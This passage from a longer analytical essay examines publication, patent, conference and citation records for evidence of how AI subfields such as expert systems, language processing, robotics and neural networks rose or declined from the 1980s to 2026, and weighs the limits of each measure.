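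But the same pattern could appear if supporters of a new archive first posted the papers they had, including older ones, and then posted less as the novelty wore off. That would produce a high first year and a lower level afterwards, and it explains the sudden fall better than a loss of funding does. And if statisticians did replace grammar specialists, that would be a change of method within language research, which can happen while the subfield's funding is growing.

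Robotics offers no comparable case, because it had no category of its own until September 1998 and too few papers to show a trend. Preprint counts can reveal a winter only if most of a subfield used the server regularly before the cuts began. Language research came closest to that in the 1990s, while robotics was still far from it in 2010.

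## Publication databases and patents since 1990

Large publication databases avoid the main weakness of the early preprint record, because they include journal and conference papers whether or not the authors post them online. But these databases cover far more than AI, so researchers must first decide which papers count as AI, and their choice affects which subfields seem to grow or decline.

### How researchers select AI papers

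In *Characterising Research Areas in the field of AI*, Belfiore, Salatino and Osborne (2022) searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly papers, for titles and abstracts containing "artificial intelligence", "machine learning", "deep learning" or "data science". In *A meso-scale cartography of the AI ecosystem*, Gargiulo, Fontaine and colleagues (2022) searched another database for 594 terms they had collected from more than 20 online glossaries.

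Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the newest edition of a yearly series, also draws on OpenAlex but uses software to select AI papers by topic. WIPO (2019), the United Nations agency for patents and other intellectual property, counted both papers and patents.

| Study | Rule for selecting papers | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belfiore and colleagues | Any of four phrases | 1990 to February 2022 | 257,000 |
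| Gargiulo and colleagues | Any of 594 terms, in journals and conferences that Web of Science indexes | 1970 to 2017 | 1,090,138 |
| WIPO | Its own scheme of AI techniques and applications | 1960 to mid-2018 | 1,636,649 |
| Stanford HAI | Topics that software assigns from titles and abstracts | 2024 only | 257,890 |

Belfiore and colleagues found about as many AI papers in 32 years as Stanford HAI counted for 2024 alone. Growth in AI publishing explains only part of the difference, since Stanford HAI counted about 102,000 papers for 2013. Their search for four phrases missed most of the field. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the network design behind today's chatbots, has none of the phrases in its title or abstract. There is often no reason to use them in papers on parsing, face recognition or scheduling either.

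The search misses more work in some subfields than in others, because two of its four phrases name machine learning or a branch of it, while none names language, vision, robotics or planning. It also misses relabelled work, such as a 1990s paper on business rules whose authors avoided the term "artificial intelligence". Belfiore and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of papers can affect the results.

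### What "declining" means in the OpenAlex study

Belfiore and colleagues divided their collection into seven periods and used software to assign topics to each paper. For each period they built a network of topics, linking two topics more strongly the more papers mentioned both. An algorithm then grouped closely linked topics into six to nine themes. They did not count papers by subfield.

They gave each theme two scores devised by the sociologist Michel Callon and colleagues. Centrality measures how strongly a theme's topics are linked to topics in other themes, and indicates how relevant the theme is to the rest of the field. Density measures how strongly the theme's own topics are linked to each other, and indicates how well developed the theme is. If papers on expert systems often mention knowledge bases but rarely mention topics from other themes, the expert systems theme has high density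 and low centrality.

A theme that scores above average on both is a "motor" theme, meaning that it leads the field. A "basic" theme is central but not dense, and a "niche" theme is dense but not central. A theme that scores low on both is either emerging or declining, and only a comparison with other periods can show which. These are six of the eight themes that recurred:

| Period | Expert systems | Reasoning | Robots | Genetic algorithms | Machine learning | Deep learning |
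|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–94 | Declining | Basic | Niche | – | Motor | – |
| 1995–99 | Declining | Motor | Basic | Motor | Basic | – |
| 2000–04 | Declining | Motor | Declining | Motor | Basic | – |
| 2005–09 | Declining | – | Motor | Motor | Declining | – |
| 2010–14 | Declining | – | – | Declining | Basic | Niche |
| 2015–19 | Declining | – | – | – | Basic | Motor |
| 2020–22 | Declining | – | – | – | Motor | Motor |

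The labels describe a theme's position relative to the others in the same period, so a "declining" theme can still produce more papers every year. Machine learning has this label for 2005–09, but WIPO found that machine learning papers increased by 25% a year from 2002 to 2005, and it describes only a slowdown between 2008 and 2013.

The column for expert systems is therefore evidence that the theme had few internal or external links in all seven periods, but not that its output fell for 32 years. The label for the first period, 1990–94, has no earlier period to support it, though it fits what is known about the end of the expert-system boom.

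A dash means Belfiore and colleagues found no matching theme, which can happen because the vocabulary changed. They treated two themes as the same if their three main topics matched, or if two matched and the third was among the other theme's top five. Data mining, one of the two themes not in the table, was a motor theme in 2010–14 but missing in 2015–19, which they attribute to the sensitivity of their algorithm.

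The robots theme may have disappeared after 2009 for the same reason. It covered robots in control systems, and its content had already shifted towards neural networks in 2005–09. The case of reasoning, which included logic programming and intelligent agents, has some outside support. Belfiore and colleagues cite Hendler's 2007 editorial, "Where are all the intelligent agents?", as a sign that research on agents had fallen short of earlier hopes.

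### Did expert systems and logic decline?

Gargiulo and colleagues' results for symbolic AI were almost the opposite of the OpenAlex study's. They sorted the papers they studied into 15 specialities and found that logic programming, in which programs consist of logical statements, faded around 1995, just as expert systems began to emerge. In the OpenAlex study, expert systems were already declining by then, and the theme that included logic programming was starting to lead the field.

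Much of this conflict probably arises because the two studies classified intelligent agents differently. Gargiulo and colleagues grouped agent-based systems with expert systems, while Belfiore and colleagues grouped them with reasoning and logic programming. If research on agents was growing in the late 1990s, that growth would have appeared in a different part of symbolic AI in each study.

Gargiulo and colleagues also measured how far AI had spread beyond computer science, mathematics and statistics. They gave every other discipline a distance from those three, based on how often papers cite the disciplines together, and averaged the squared distances over all AI papers. AI papers became more concentrated in and near the three disciplines from 1988 until 2010, then spread out again.

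Those dates nearly match Kautz's long winter of 1988 to 2011. But according to WIPO, the number of AI papers grew by 8% a year from 1996 to 2001 and 18% a year from 2002 to 2007. Other disciplines may have lost interest in AI while computer scientists kept working on it, or AI may have grown in every discipline but fastest in computer science, and neither would be a general collapse of research.

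WIPO's history of symbolic AI starts with a boom in its logic programming category, where papers rose from 208 in 1982 to 2,986 in 1985. Logic programming was the first AI technique to reach 200 papers a year. Expert systems make up most of the category, at least among patents, where their share is 99.5%. Patent filings in the category have been steady since the late 1980s, with a moderate increase to between 1,500 and 2,000 a year in 2015 and 2016.

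The steady rate of expert-system filings conflicts with the idea that the second winter wiped out expert systems, but doesn't disprove it. WIPO found that patents in most AI techniques start rising quickly about ten years after scientific papers do, so filings in the 1990s could reflect research from the boom. Japanese companies also make up 12 of the top 20 applicants for AI patents, so a worldwide total might not reveal a loss of interest in the United States. Even at a steady rate, expert-system filings became a smaller share of AI patent filings as machine learning filings multiplied.

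The vocabulary of preprints changed more clearly. *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next* (Hao, 2019) covers all abstracts in arXiv's artificial intelligence section up to 18 November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, those related to rule-based systems, such as "logic", "constraint" and "rule", declined most, while words such as "data", "network" and "performance" grew most.

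Hao attributes the decline to the failure of the approach. People had to write too many rules before a system could do anything useful, which raised costs and slowed projects, so researchers turned to programs that could extract rules from data. The word counts fit this account, but Hao counted uses per 1,000 words, and that rate can fall even if more papers use a word. The counts would therefore also fit a field in which logicians wrote as many papers as ever while newcomers wrote about neural networks.

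The early abstracts in Hao's chart of these words may also have used "logic" and "rule" more often than the field as a whole did. The chart begins in 2000, when the organisers of a workshop on nonmonotonic reasoning put their proceedings on arXiv. The AI section also had a large number of articles from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, many of them on logic and search.

### Deep learning and the methods it overtook

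Hao found that several ways of learning from data competed through the 1990s and 2000s, so neural networks did not directly replace hand-written rules. Their competitors included Bayesian networks, support vector machines (which separate categories of data with the widest possible margin) and evolutionary algorithms (which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection). Neural networks pulled ahead after 2012, when Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet image recognition competition by more than ten percentage points.

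Because each decade since the 1950s had favoured a different technique, Hao forecast that deep learning "could soon be on its way out". Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Hao that the 2020s should follow the same pattern.

Deep learning instead became more dominant, and in late 2026 no other technique is close to replacing it. The large language models and image generators of the 2020s are all deep neural networks. For 2024, Stanford HAI counted 34,210 publications on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) records an increase in generative AI inventions from about 14,000 in 2023 to 37,808 in 2025.

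Some rival methods did decline. Genetic algorithms, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, led the field in the OpenAlex study until 2009, but were declining by 2010–14 and then disappeared. Gargiulo and colleagues found that work on optimisation and on dimensionality reduction, which compresses data into fewer variables, fell quickly as deep learning grew. Dimensionality reduction was increasingly combined with deep learning, but optimisation was not, which Gargiulo and colleagues interpret as a gradual loss of interest in optimisation.

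This pattern fits displacement better than a winter, because these methods faded while AI as a whole was booming. Many researchers also kept working on them. Evolutionary computation still had 17,460 publications in 2024, according to Stanford HAI.

Papers on one technique, probabilistic reasoning, show a clear decline after peaking at about 500 in 2007, WIPO reports. But WIPO files probabilistic graphical models, which include Bayesian networks, under machine learning. Part of the decline could therefore reflect a change in the terms authors used, with similar work continuing but counted as machine learning.

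### Vision, language and robotics

Counting papers at leading conferences avoids the problem of choosing search terms, because each conference belongs to a known subfield. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, collected 106,622 papers from 13 conferences held between 2000 and mid-2024. They took their five subfields from CSRankings, a website that ranks computer science departments by publications.

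| Subfield | Conferences | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | CVPR, ECCV, ICCV | 28,934 | 27.1% |
| General AI | AAAI, IJCAI | 24,248 | 22.7% |
| Machine learning | ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS | 23,135 | 21.7% |
| The web and information retrieval | SIGIR, WWW | 23,025 | 21.6% |
| Natural language processing | ACL, EMNLP, NAACL | 7,280 | 6.8% |

Robotics and planning have no category of their own. The data include planning papers from AAAI and IJCAI under general AI but leave out those from ICAPS, the specialist planning conference. They also leave out ICRA and IROS, the main robotics conferences.

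The total for language looks too low, at about 300 papers a year from three conferences, compared with more than 900 a year from the two conferences on the web and information retrieval. Li and colleagues included only papers that were longer than six pages and had a DOI, a permanent identifier that many conference papers lack. This filter probably removed much more of the language literature than of the web literature, so the table is unreliable for comparing the sizes of the two subfields.

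All five subfields grew over the period, and growth accelerated after 2015. Li and colleagues describe only one fall, a dip in general AI in 2012, which they attribute to the conference calendar. The number of papers peaked in 2023, but the data for 2024 stop halfway through the year.

Li and colleagues describe the trend in citations but don't give a total for each subfield. Citations rose in all five subfields, accelerated after 2013 and peaked for papers from 2020. They probably fell for later papers because those have had less time to collect citations. Vision has the most influential conferences by the h-index, the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each. CVPR scores 634, and ICML and NeurIPS score between 300 and 400.

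Judging by the most-cited papers, the label "general AI" now has little to do with symbolic AI. Four of the top five from AAAI and IJCAI are about images, and the fifth uses a neural network to forecast time series. None is about planning, logic or knowledge representation. A count of papers from these two conferences would therefore show growth even if the number on symbolic AI had fallen.

Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did include robotics in a similar study of conference papers from 1995 to 2020, *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*. They found that vision, machine learning and language gained more papers than robotics and data mining did, and vision was still the largest subfield.

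Preprint counts suggest the opposite for robotics. Stanford HAI's *2021 AI Index Report* (2021), also the source of the 2020 robotics count used earlier, shows that robotics preprints increased elevenfold between 2015 and 2020. Machine learning preprints increased tenfold, and AI preprints as a whole increased about sixfold, from 5,478 to 34,736.

The two results are compatible because robotics started from a small base. Robotics researchers were also late to adopt arXiv, so some of the elevenfold increase must come from people posting work they would previously have published only at conferences.

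### The newest counts by topic

The most recent broad count of publications, from Stanford HAI, covers 2024. The total was 6.3% higher than in 2023 and about two and a half times the 2013 total. Topics overlap, so their shares of the total add up to more than 100%.

| Topic | Publications in 2024 | Share of AI publications |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 195,890 | 76.0% |
| Computer vision | 118,490 | 45.9% |
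| Pattern recognition | 59,050 | 22.9% |
| Natural language processing | 52,990 | 20.5% |
| Generative AI | 34,210 | 13.3% |
| Knowledge-based systems | 20,590 | 8.0% |
| Evolutionary computation | 17,460 | 6.8% |
| Multi-agent systems | 13,970 | 5.4% |
| Logic and reasoning | 11,500 | 4.5% |
| Robotics | 5,010 | 1.9% |

Stanford HAI gives machine learning 37% and vision 22.4%, but these are shares of all the topic labels in the list. Dividing each topic's count by the 257,890 publications gives 76% and 46%, which are the figures to compare with Tang and colleagues' shares of preprints.

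The total for machine learning depends partly on how the software assigns topics. When it finds a specific topic, it also adds broader ones, so a paper on a particular kind of neural network can also count as machine learning.

Knowledge-based systems and logic still have a substantial literature, although the OpenAlex study might suggest that the subject has almost disappeared. The 20,590 publications on knowledge-based systems are nearly seven times the number of logic programming papers that WIPO counted for 1985, at the height of the expert systems boom. However, the categories differ, and many of the newer papers may combine stored knowledge with neural networks.

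Robotics, by contrast, looks far too small. It has a quarter as many publications as knowledge-based systems, yet the robotics conferences ICRA and IROS each drew at least 7,000 people in 2025. The software probably leaves out many robotics papers that are about mechanics or control and do not mention a recognised AI topic.

The list does not include planning. The closest substitute in the same report is attendance at ICAPS, which was about 270 in 2025, compared with 26,380 at NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference. Stanford HAI describes ICAPS attendance as stable. Planning research is therefore small next to machine learning, but these figures show no sign of a recent collapse.

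### Patents and the growth of planning

Of these records, only patents have a category for planning and scheduling. WIPO (2019) identified nearly 340,000 AI inventions since the 1950s, counting applications for the same invention in several countries as one. It classified them by technique, such as machine learning or fuzzy logic, by task, such as vision or planning, and by industry. Vision was by far the most common task, with 167,038 inventions, or 49% of the total.

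Planning grew faster than vision. Filings for planning and scheduling increased by 37% a year between 2013 and 2016, as Strategic Finance's *WIPO US and China lead the world in AI innovation* notes in a summary of the same data. Vision grew by 24% a year, robotics by 55% and patents in all areas of technology by 10%. Over three years these rates multiply as follows:

- Planning and scheduling: 1.37³ ≈ 2.6 times as many filings
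- Computer vision: 1.24³ ≈ 1.9 times as many
- Robotics: 1.55³ ≈ 3.7 times as many

Patent filings in deep learning grew fastest, by 175% a year. They reached 2,399 in 2016, which implies only about 115 in 2013. Over the same period, annual filings in computer vision rose by about 10,000.

Planning patents grew while planning was a minor topic in the research literature, which shows that demand for the task remained strong. Companies make up 26 of the top 30 applicants for AI patents, and scheduling deliveries, machines or staff has obvious commercial uses. The growth does not prove that research on planning revived, because companies could have been applying older methods or using machine learning for scheduling.

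WIPO offers no newer figure for planning. Its list, *Patent Analytics Reports on AI Inventions*, includes three studies, and only the 2019 study covers all of AI. The 2024 and 2026 reports cover generative AI and classify inventions by model type and data type. WIPO puts generative AI at 8.7% of the more than 435,000 AI inventions published in 2025, up from 4.2% in 2017. Language models accounted for 14,100 inventions in 2025. Generative adversarial networks, an older method in which one network produces artificial images and another tries to detect them, accounted for 5,200.

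One company's decisions can also change patent counts. The Japanese company SoftBank owns 2,985 generative AI inventions, almost all published in 2025. That is about 8% of the world total for the year. Counts also depend on definitions. Stanford HAI counts 131,121 AI patents for 2024, less than a third of WIPO's figure for 2025, mainly because it includes only granted patents.

### Where the records agree and disagree

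The records are most consistent on the growth of machine learning and vision, and least consistent on robotics and the branches of symbolic AI, where researchers draw the boundaries differently.

| Subfield | Rose | Stalled, fell or disappeared | Likely reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning and deep learning | All records, over the whole period | Machine learning "declining" in 2005–09 (Belfiore and colleagues) | The label measures links between topics; papers were still increasing |
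| Computer vision | Conferences (Li and colleagues; Liang and colleagues); patents (WIPO) | None | No disagreement, but the OpenAlex study has no recurring vision theme |
| Natural language processing | Conferences (Li and colleagues; Liang and colleagues); preprints (Stanford HAI) | None | The records differ on size, partly because of filters on length and DOIs |
| Robotics | Preprints (Stanford HAI); patents (WIPO) | Missing after 2009 (Belfiore and colleagues); smaller gains than vision (Liang and colleagues) | Changing vocabulary, late use of arXiv, and robotics papers that do not count as AI |
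| Expert systems | From about 1995 (Gargiulo and colleagues) | "Declining" from 1990 to 2022 (Belfiore and colleagues); steady patent filings (WIPO) | Only one study groups agents with expert systems; patents follow research after a delay |
| Logic and reasoning | Leading from 1995 to 2004 (Belfiore and colleagues) | Logic programming faded around 1995 (Gargiulo and colleagues); "logic" and "rule" became rarer (Hao) | Agents raise the reasoning theme in one study; word frequency measures share |
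| Genetic algorithms and optimisation | Leading from 1995 to 2009 (Belfiore and colleagues) | Fell as deep learning grew (Belfiore and colleagues; Gargiulo and colleagues) | Little disagreement |
| Planning and scheduling | Patents, 2013 to 2016 (Strategic Finance) | None | The other records have no category for it |

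## Text and citation studies: changes of method inside the subfields

The databases all show that language research grew, but paper counts do not show whether researchers wrote grammars by hand or estimated probabilities from data. Changes of method can be detected in the words papers use and the works they cite. The evidence is best for language research, because the ACL Anthology holds the full text of papers from its main conferences and journal.

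### How a topic model works

*Studying the History of Ideas Using Topic Models* (Hall, Jurafsky and Manning, 2008) analysed about 12,500 papers from the Anthology and charted trends from 1978 to 2006. A topic model is a program that finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same papers. It represents each paper as a mix of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, then adjusts the mixes and probabilities to fit the texts. Hall and colleagues labelled one group, which begins "model", "word", "probability", as "probabilistic models", and another, which begins "plan", "discourse", "speaker", as "plan-based dialogue".

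The choice of topics also depends partly on human judgement. Hall and colleagues kept 36 of the 100 topics from a first run, chose starting words for ten more that they thought were missing, and ran the program again.

They measured a topic's strength in a given year as the fraction of a paper's words that belong to the topic, averaged over that year's papers. If a topic supplied 60%, 30% and none of the words in a year's three papers, its strength would be 30%.

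### From hand-written rules to probabilities

Probabilistic models started to become more prominent around 1988. Classification, statistical parsing and statistical translation also rose strongly. Of the ten papers from 1988 that best fit probabilistic models and classification, six were about speech or came from authors who had already published on speech recognition, including groups at IBM and AT&T. Only one of the ten appeared at the association's own annual conference, so anyone who followed only that meeting would have noticed the change late.

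The three topics that declined most were computational semantics, which translates sentences into logical formulas; story understanding, which uses stored knowledge about the world to interpret a text; and plan-based dialogue, which works out a speaker's goals. For example, someone who asks when a train leaves probably wants to catch it. Plan-based dialogue applied ideas from planning to language, so part of the history of planning is in papers that a database would file under language.

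Hall and colleagues combined all the topics on meaning, old and new, to check whether researchers had simply moved to newer ones, such as choosing the right sense of an ambiguous word. The combined share still fell steeply until about 2001, then levelled off. Some of the fall could come from a change in how people wrote, because a paper that uses a classifier to choose between two senses of "bank" spends many of its words on the classifier.

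The share of work on meaning was already falling during the boom of 1980 to 1987, so the second AI winter cannot have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it.

Research on translation and dialogue continued, but its methods changed. Statistical translation replaced older systems built on dictionaries and grammatical analysis, and more practical systems that worked with speech replaced plan-based dialogue. Unification grammars, a family of hand-written grammars that combine sets of grammatical features, peaked around 1990.

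### Where the researchers went

Anderson, McFarland and Jurafsky (2012), in *Towards a Computational History of the ACL*, used the same kind of model to track researchers. They assigned each paper and its authors to every topic that made up at least a tenth of the paper's content. For each year from 1980 to 2008, they counted how many people worked on each pair of topics, then grouped the years with similar patterns.

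| Years | What authors worked on |
|---|---|
| 1980–1988 | Understanding, parsing, grammars, dialogue and knowledge about words |
| 1989–1994 | US government evaluations of information extraction and spoken language |
| 1995–2001 | No stable pattern, as authors kept changing topics |
| 2002–2008 | Statistical translation, new kinds of parsing, sentiment analysis |

The evaluations of 1989 to 1994 were competitions on a shared task. In the Message Understanding Conferences, programs read reports of events and filled in forms about them, and only groups that entered a system could attend. A second series, the Air Travel Information System, had programs answer spoken questions about flights and fares. DARPA supported both series and ran workshops to bring speech and language researchers together.

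Anderson and colleagues then counted how many authors in one topic appeared in a different topic three years later. Many researchers moved from the government evaluations to statistical methods. For example, people who had taken part in the Message Understanding Conferences were the first to work on recognising names in text. The change of method began around 1988 and took most of a decade, with probabilistic topics becoming central in the mid-1990s.

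These dates are hard to reconcile with the view that a winter ended the older approach to language. The evaluations overlap almost completely with the usual dates of the second winter, yet DARPA was funding language research and attracting new people to it. This fits Senator's observation that funders in those years favoured specific applications. Sponsors may even have sped up the change of method, since a competition with a numerical score rewards systems that researchers can tune on data.

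The end of the evaluations shows how a publication record can exaggerate a decline. In Hall and colleagues' data, speech recognition rises sharply in 1989 and drops after 1994. These are exactly the years of the DARPA workshops, whose papers are in the Anthology. Anderson and colleagues found that 25 of the 50 most prolific authors who first appeared in 1989 were speech researchers, and that 16 of the 25 never published in the association's conferences again after the evaluations. They could still publish in electrical engineering, where speech recognition has its roots, so their departure does not mean that speech research declined.

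The years of constant movement, 1995 to 2001, cover most of what Tang and colleagues call the embryo stage. The loss of speech researchers probably explains little of the fall in language preprints in 1995, because the early users of the preprint server mostly wrote about grammar and logic.

Anderson and colleagues also measured how many authors stayed in the field, by dividing the number who published in both of two successive three-year periods by the number who published in at least one of them. This overlap jumped during the evaluations, fell when they ended, and reached its highest level after 2002. It never fell back to its 1980s level, which they see as a lasting benefit of the government programme. The measure understates how many authors stay when a field is growing. If 100 authors all stay and 100 newcomers join them, the overlap is only 50%.

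### Whom language researchers cite

Citations also show this change. *We are Who We Cite* (Wahle, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) traced 3.1 million citations from 76,745 papers in the Anthology. The share of citations going to computer science rose from about 54% in 1990 to 83% in 2020. Linguistics' share of the citations outside computer science fell from 60.3% in 2000 to 26.9% in 2020, and most of the difference went to mathematics.

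Machine learning's share of language researchers' citations to computer science was already growing in the 1980s, when it rose from 3.9% to 10.1%. The rest of AI's share stayed between 21.9% and 27.5% throughout, so machine learning did not grow by reducing that share.

The rise in the 1980s does not necessarily reflect work on neural networks or even on statistical methods. Much machine learning of that decade searched for rules among hypotheses built from symbolic knowledge, as Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) explain in *Neurons spike back*, a history of the rivalry between symbolic AI and neural networks. The percentages also come from a small literature, so a few papers with long reference lists could affect them.

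Wahle and colleagues put machine learning's share for the whole period at 11.1%. They also write that it received 2.5 times as many citations as linguistics, but their percentages imply a ratio between 1.2 and 1.5. The early growth of machine learning's influence is therefore better established than its eventual size.

Citations to machine learning may understate that influence. The share of language papers' citations that went to other language papers rose from one in 20 in 1980 to two in five in 2020. Once language researchers had published their own versions of a learning method, later authors could cite those instead of the original. Wahle and colleagues worry that the field has become insular, but a larger literature also gives authors more work within the field to cite.

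Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that AI as a whole relied less and less on psychology and cognitive science. This fits a decline of symbolic AI, which developed alongside cognitive science and had a similar focus on reasoning, but it could also fit a loss of interest in the neural network research of the 1980s, since the researchers who revived neural networks then were also trying to explain the mind.

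The study covers 60 years of publications. Frank adds, in *The evolution of AI research and the study of its social implications*, that industrial laboratories have overtaken universities as the centres of the citation network. This could help a method spread quickly if a few companies prefer it. These results describe AI's links with other disciplines and institutions, but do not show which subfields gained or lost influence.

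### Language, learning and vision since 2015

*How Does Research Evolve?* (Muntakim, Khan and colleagues, June 2026) compares the subfields of language, vision and machine learning, using 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024. The language and vision papers come from several conferences each, while the machine learning papers come only from NeurIPS. The researchers searched the papers for sentences that stated a limitation, proposed future work or disputed a result, then linked papers according to whether one extended, answered or contradicted another.

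Muntakim and colleagues' 573,126 links depend partly on how similar the papers' texts are, so many are not actual citations. Three human judges examined 300 of the links, and a majority accepted the label for 79.9%. As a check, Muntakim and colleagues also analysed 138,049 real citations among papers in the collection.

From 2022 to 2024, papers in each subfield cited their own subfield about twice as often as expected if authors took no account of subfield. Vision papers cited machine learning slightly more than expected (1.12 times the expected rate), but cited language at only 0.11 times the expected rate. Language papers cited vision at 0.06 times the expected rate. Vision and language researchers can still adopt the same method without citing each other, because both can take it from machine learning.

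Muntakim and colleagues looked for rising and declining topics by dividing the number of papers on each topic from 2022–24 by the number from 2019–21. They identified each topic by its most typical paper, so the descriptions below are approximate.

| Subfield | Topic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | Image generation with diffusion models | 2.70 |
| Language | Speech models that learn from unlabelled recordings | 2.67 |
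| Vision | Reconstructing the human body in three dimensions | 2.53 |
| Language | Large language models | 2.39 |
| Machine learning | Training very deep networks | 0.85 |
| Machine learning | Learning to act from recorded data | 0.65 |
| Machine learning | Fairness in statistical learning | 0.58 |
| Machine learning | Inference in probabilistic models | 0.51 |

The declining topics that Muntakim and colleagues describe as classical machine learning include training very deep networks, which is a deep learning topic. The list therefore does not show deep learning replacing everything else. The topic may have declined because its problems became less urgent as researchers solved them.

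The ratios also depend on how Muntakim and colleagues chose the papers. They aimed for about 1,500 from each subfield in each year, however many papers the conferences published. Suppose a conference grows from 2,000 papers to 3,500 while a topic grows from 100 to 140. The topic's share falls from 5% to 4%, so a sample of 1,500 would contain 75 of its papers at first and 60 later. The ratio would be 0.8, which would count as a decline even though the topic grew by 40%.

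Vision topics have the opposite problem. If the collection contains few vision papers from the early years, many vision topics would appear to grow even if the research had not changed. At 1,500 a year, the collection's 9,754 vision papers would fill only six and a half years, and Muntakim and colleagues label 2019–2021 the period when "Vision joins".

### The fall and return of neural networks

Neural networks are the clearest case of an approach that lost its standing and later recovered it. Cardon and colleagues found 106,278 publications in Web of Science that mention neural-network terms such as "perceptron" or "deep learning", and 65,522 that mention symbolic AI terms such as "expert system" or "theorem prover". They plotted the ratio between the numbers of cited publications in the two sets from 1935 to 2005.

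Neural networks were the leading approach in the 1940s and 1950s, when the subject belonged to cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. Symbolic AI led from the mid-1960s until the early 1990s, and neural networks regained the lead in the mid-1990s. A separate map of the 100 authors most cited in publications on artificial intelligence shows a similar split between a symbolic camp and a neural camp, which also includes specialists in other learning methods, such as decision trees.

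The curve probably reflects hindsight. It starts in 1935, before most of the search terms existed, so it seems to place each cited work in the year it was published. Deep learning papers from 2017 often cite a 1943 article by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, which presented the first mathematical model of a neural network, and each citation adds to the apparent importance of neural networks in the 1940s. The return of neural networks in the mid-1990s may likewise show which papers of that time later proved useful. In Hao's account, neural networks were only one of several competing methods until 2012.

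The collapse of the expert systems market at the end of the 1980s would also have lifted neural networks' relative position, even without new work on them. But there was new work. Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a 1979 meeting in California that brought together biologists, physicists and computer scientists, and the group published two influential volumes in 1986. Falling computer prices helped by letting researchers outside the favoured laboratories afford enough computing power.

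The group called its approach "parallel distributed processing", partly to avoid the bad reputation of "connectionism", the older name for research on neural networks. Cardon and colleagues searched for neither term, so they would have missed papers from the revival that used only those names.

### What *Perceptrons* proved

Many histories blame the fall of neural networks on *Perceptrons*, the 1969 book by Minsky and Papert about networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. The best-known example of their limits is the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. Let each input, x₁ and x₂, be 1 when it is on and 0 when it is off. A single unit multiplies them by weights w₁ and w₂, and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold t. To compute exclusive-or, it must satisfy four conditions:

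- Neither input on, so it must not fire: 0 ≤ t
- Only the first on, so it must fire: w₁ > t
- Only the second on, so it must fire: w₂ > t
- Both on, so it must not fire: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

Adding the second and third conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is at least zero, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the fourth condition. No suitable weights exist, so training cannot find them.

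The same limit applies to larger problems such as parity, which means deciding whether an image contains an odd number of black points. If all points but two are kept white, parity is the exclusive-or of those two, so a single layer that reads the points directly cannot compute it. Minsky and Papert also showed that these networks had trouble deciding whether a figure is connected, meaning all in one piece.

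The book did not prove that networks with more layers share these limits. Two extra units are enough to compute exclusive-or. One fires if at least one input is on, the other fires if both are on, and the output fires when the first is active and the second is not. Minsky and Papert predicted, but did not prove, that extensions of the perceptron would be "sterile". In 1969 researchers lacked a good way to train the extra layers, which back-propagation later supplied.

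### Did the book cause the decline?

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) argues that Minsky and Papert's proofs alone did not settle the controversy. According to the official history, the proofs showed that neural networks could make no further progress and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran attributes this reading to the rise of symbolic AI as an institution with control over money and authority. Specialists at the time drew different conclusions from the same results. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, researchers rewrote the official history.

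The distribution of funding supports Olazaran's argument. According to Cardon and colleagues, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of AI research funding from ARPA (DARPA's earlier name) and the US Air Force between 1964 and 1974. Minsky and Papert belonged to this group, which already dominated funding five years before their book appeared. Cardon and colleagues' curve also shows symbolic AI taking the lead in the mid-1960s, so the book cannot have started the decline.

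Minsky and Papert's book could still have made the decline deeper and longer. Cardon and colleagues describe it as an "excommunication" with lasting consequences, though they think its effects probably went further than Minsky and Papert intended. But Frank Rosenblatt, the perceptron's inventor and main champion, died in 1971. Funding for neural networks then dried up, and by the early 1970s sponsors were losing patience with symbolic AI as well. With so few people in the field and so many setbacks within about five years, nobody can separate the book's effect from that of the other setbacks.

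Papert disliked the standard version of events. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the website Daily Papert, he writes that it gives him a role in a "romantic story" in which symbolic AI and neural networks are sister sciences born to cybernetics. He says he is not a neutral observer. Many of the people who revived neural networks and retold their history are not neutral either.

The later success of neural networks counts against the claim that the approach had simply failed. A vision researcher interviewed by Cardon and colleagues said that someone at the 2012 image recognition contest asked Yann LeCun whether the winning neural networks were fundamentally different from those he had invented in the 1980s. LeCun replied that they were exactly the same. He was exaggerating if he meant every detail, but data and computing power had changed far more than the basic idea.

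### Methods, subfields and causes

Hand-written grammars, older translation systems and, for about two decades, neural networks became less common as other methods took over the same tasks. A subfield declines only when fewer people work on the task itself. Language research as a whole did not decline in this sense between 1980 and 2008, because new authors kept joining and new topics kept appearing.

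Story understanding is harder to classify. It was defined by a task, but its vocabulary faded and no other method immediately took over that task. Many researchers turned to narrower problems that they could score, such as filling in forms about events. The field seems to have set the original task aside for a time because it had lost its method.

Citations are poor evidence of why these changes happened, because researchers seldom write that a method has failed. Only 1.5% of the links in Muntakim and colleagues' collection are disputes, and human judges fully accepted 63% of the disputes they checked. Most of those they did not fully accept described a difference of method rather than a disagreement.

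Researchers who abandon an approach usually just stop citing it. They also stop if they lose a grant, retire or find a more fashionable problem, and the citation curve looks the same in each case. Rosenblatt's death and the loss of funding for neural networks would both have appeared in the literature only as fewer papers and citations. To tell whether a method failed or lost its funding, historians need to know which grants sponsors cut, when, and what reasons they gave.

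## Funding decisions and official reviews

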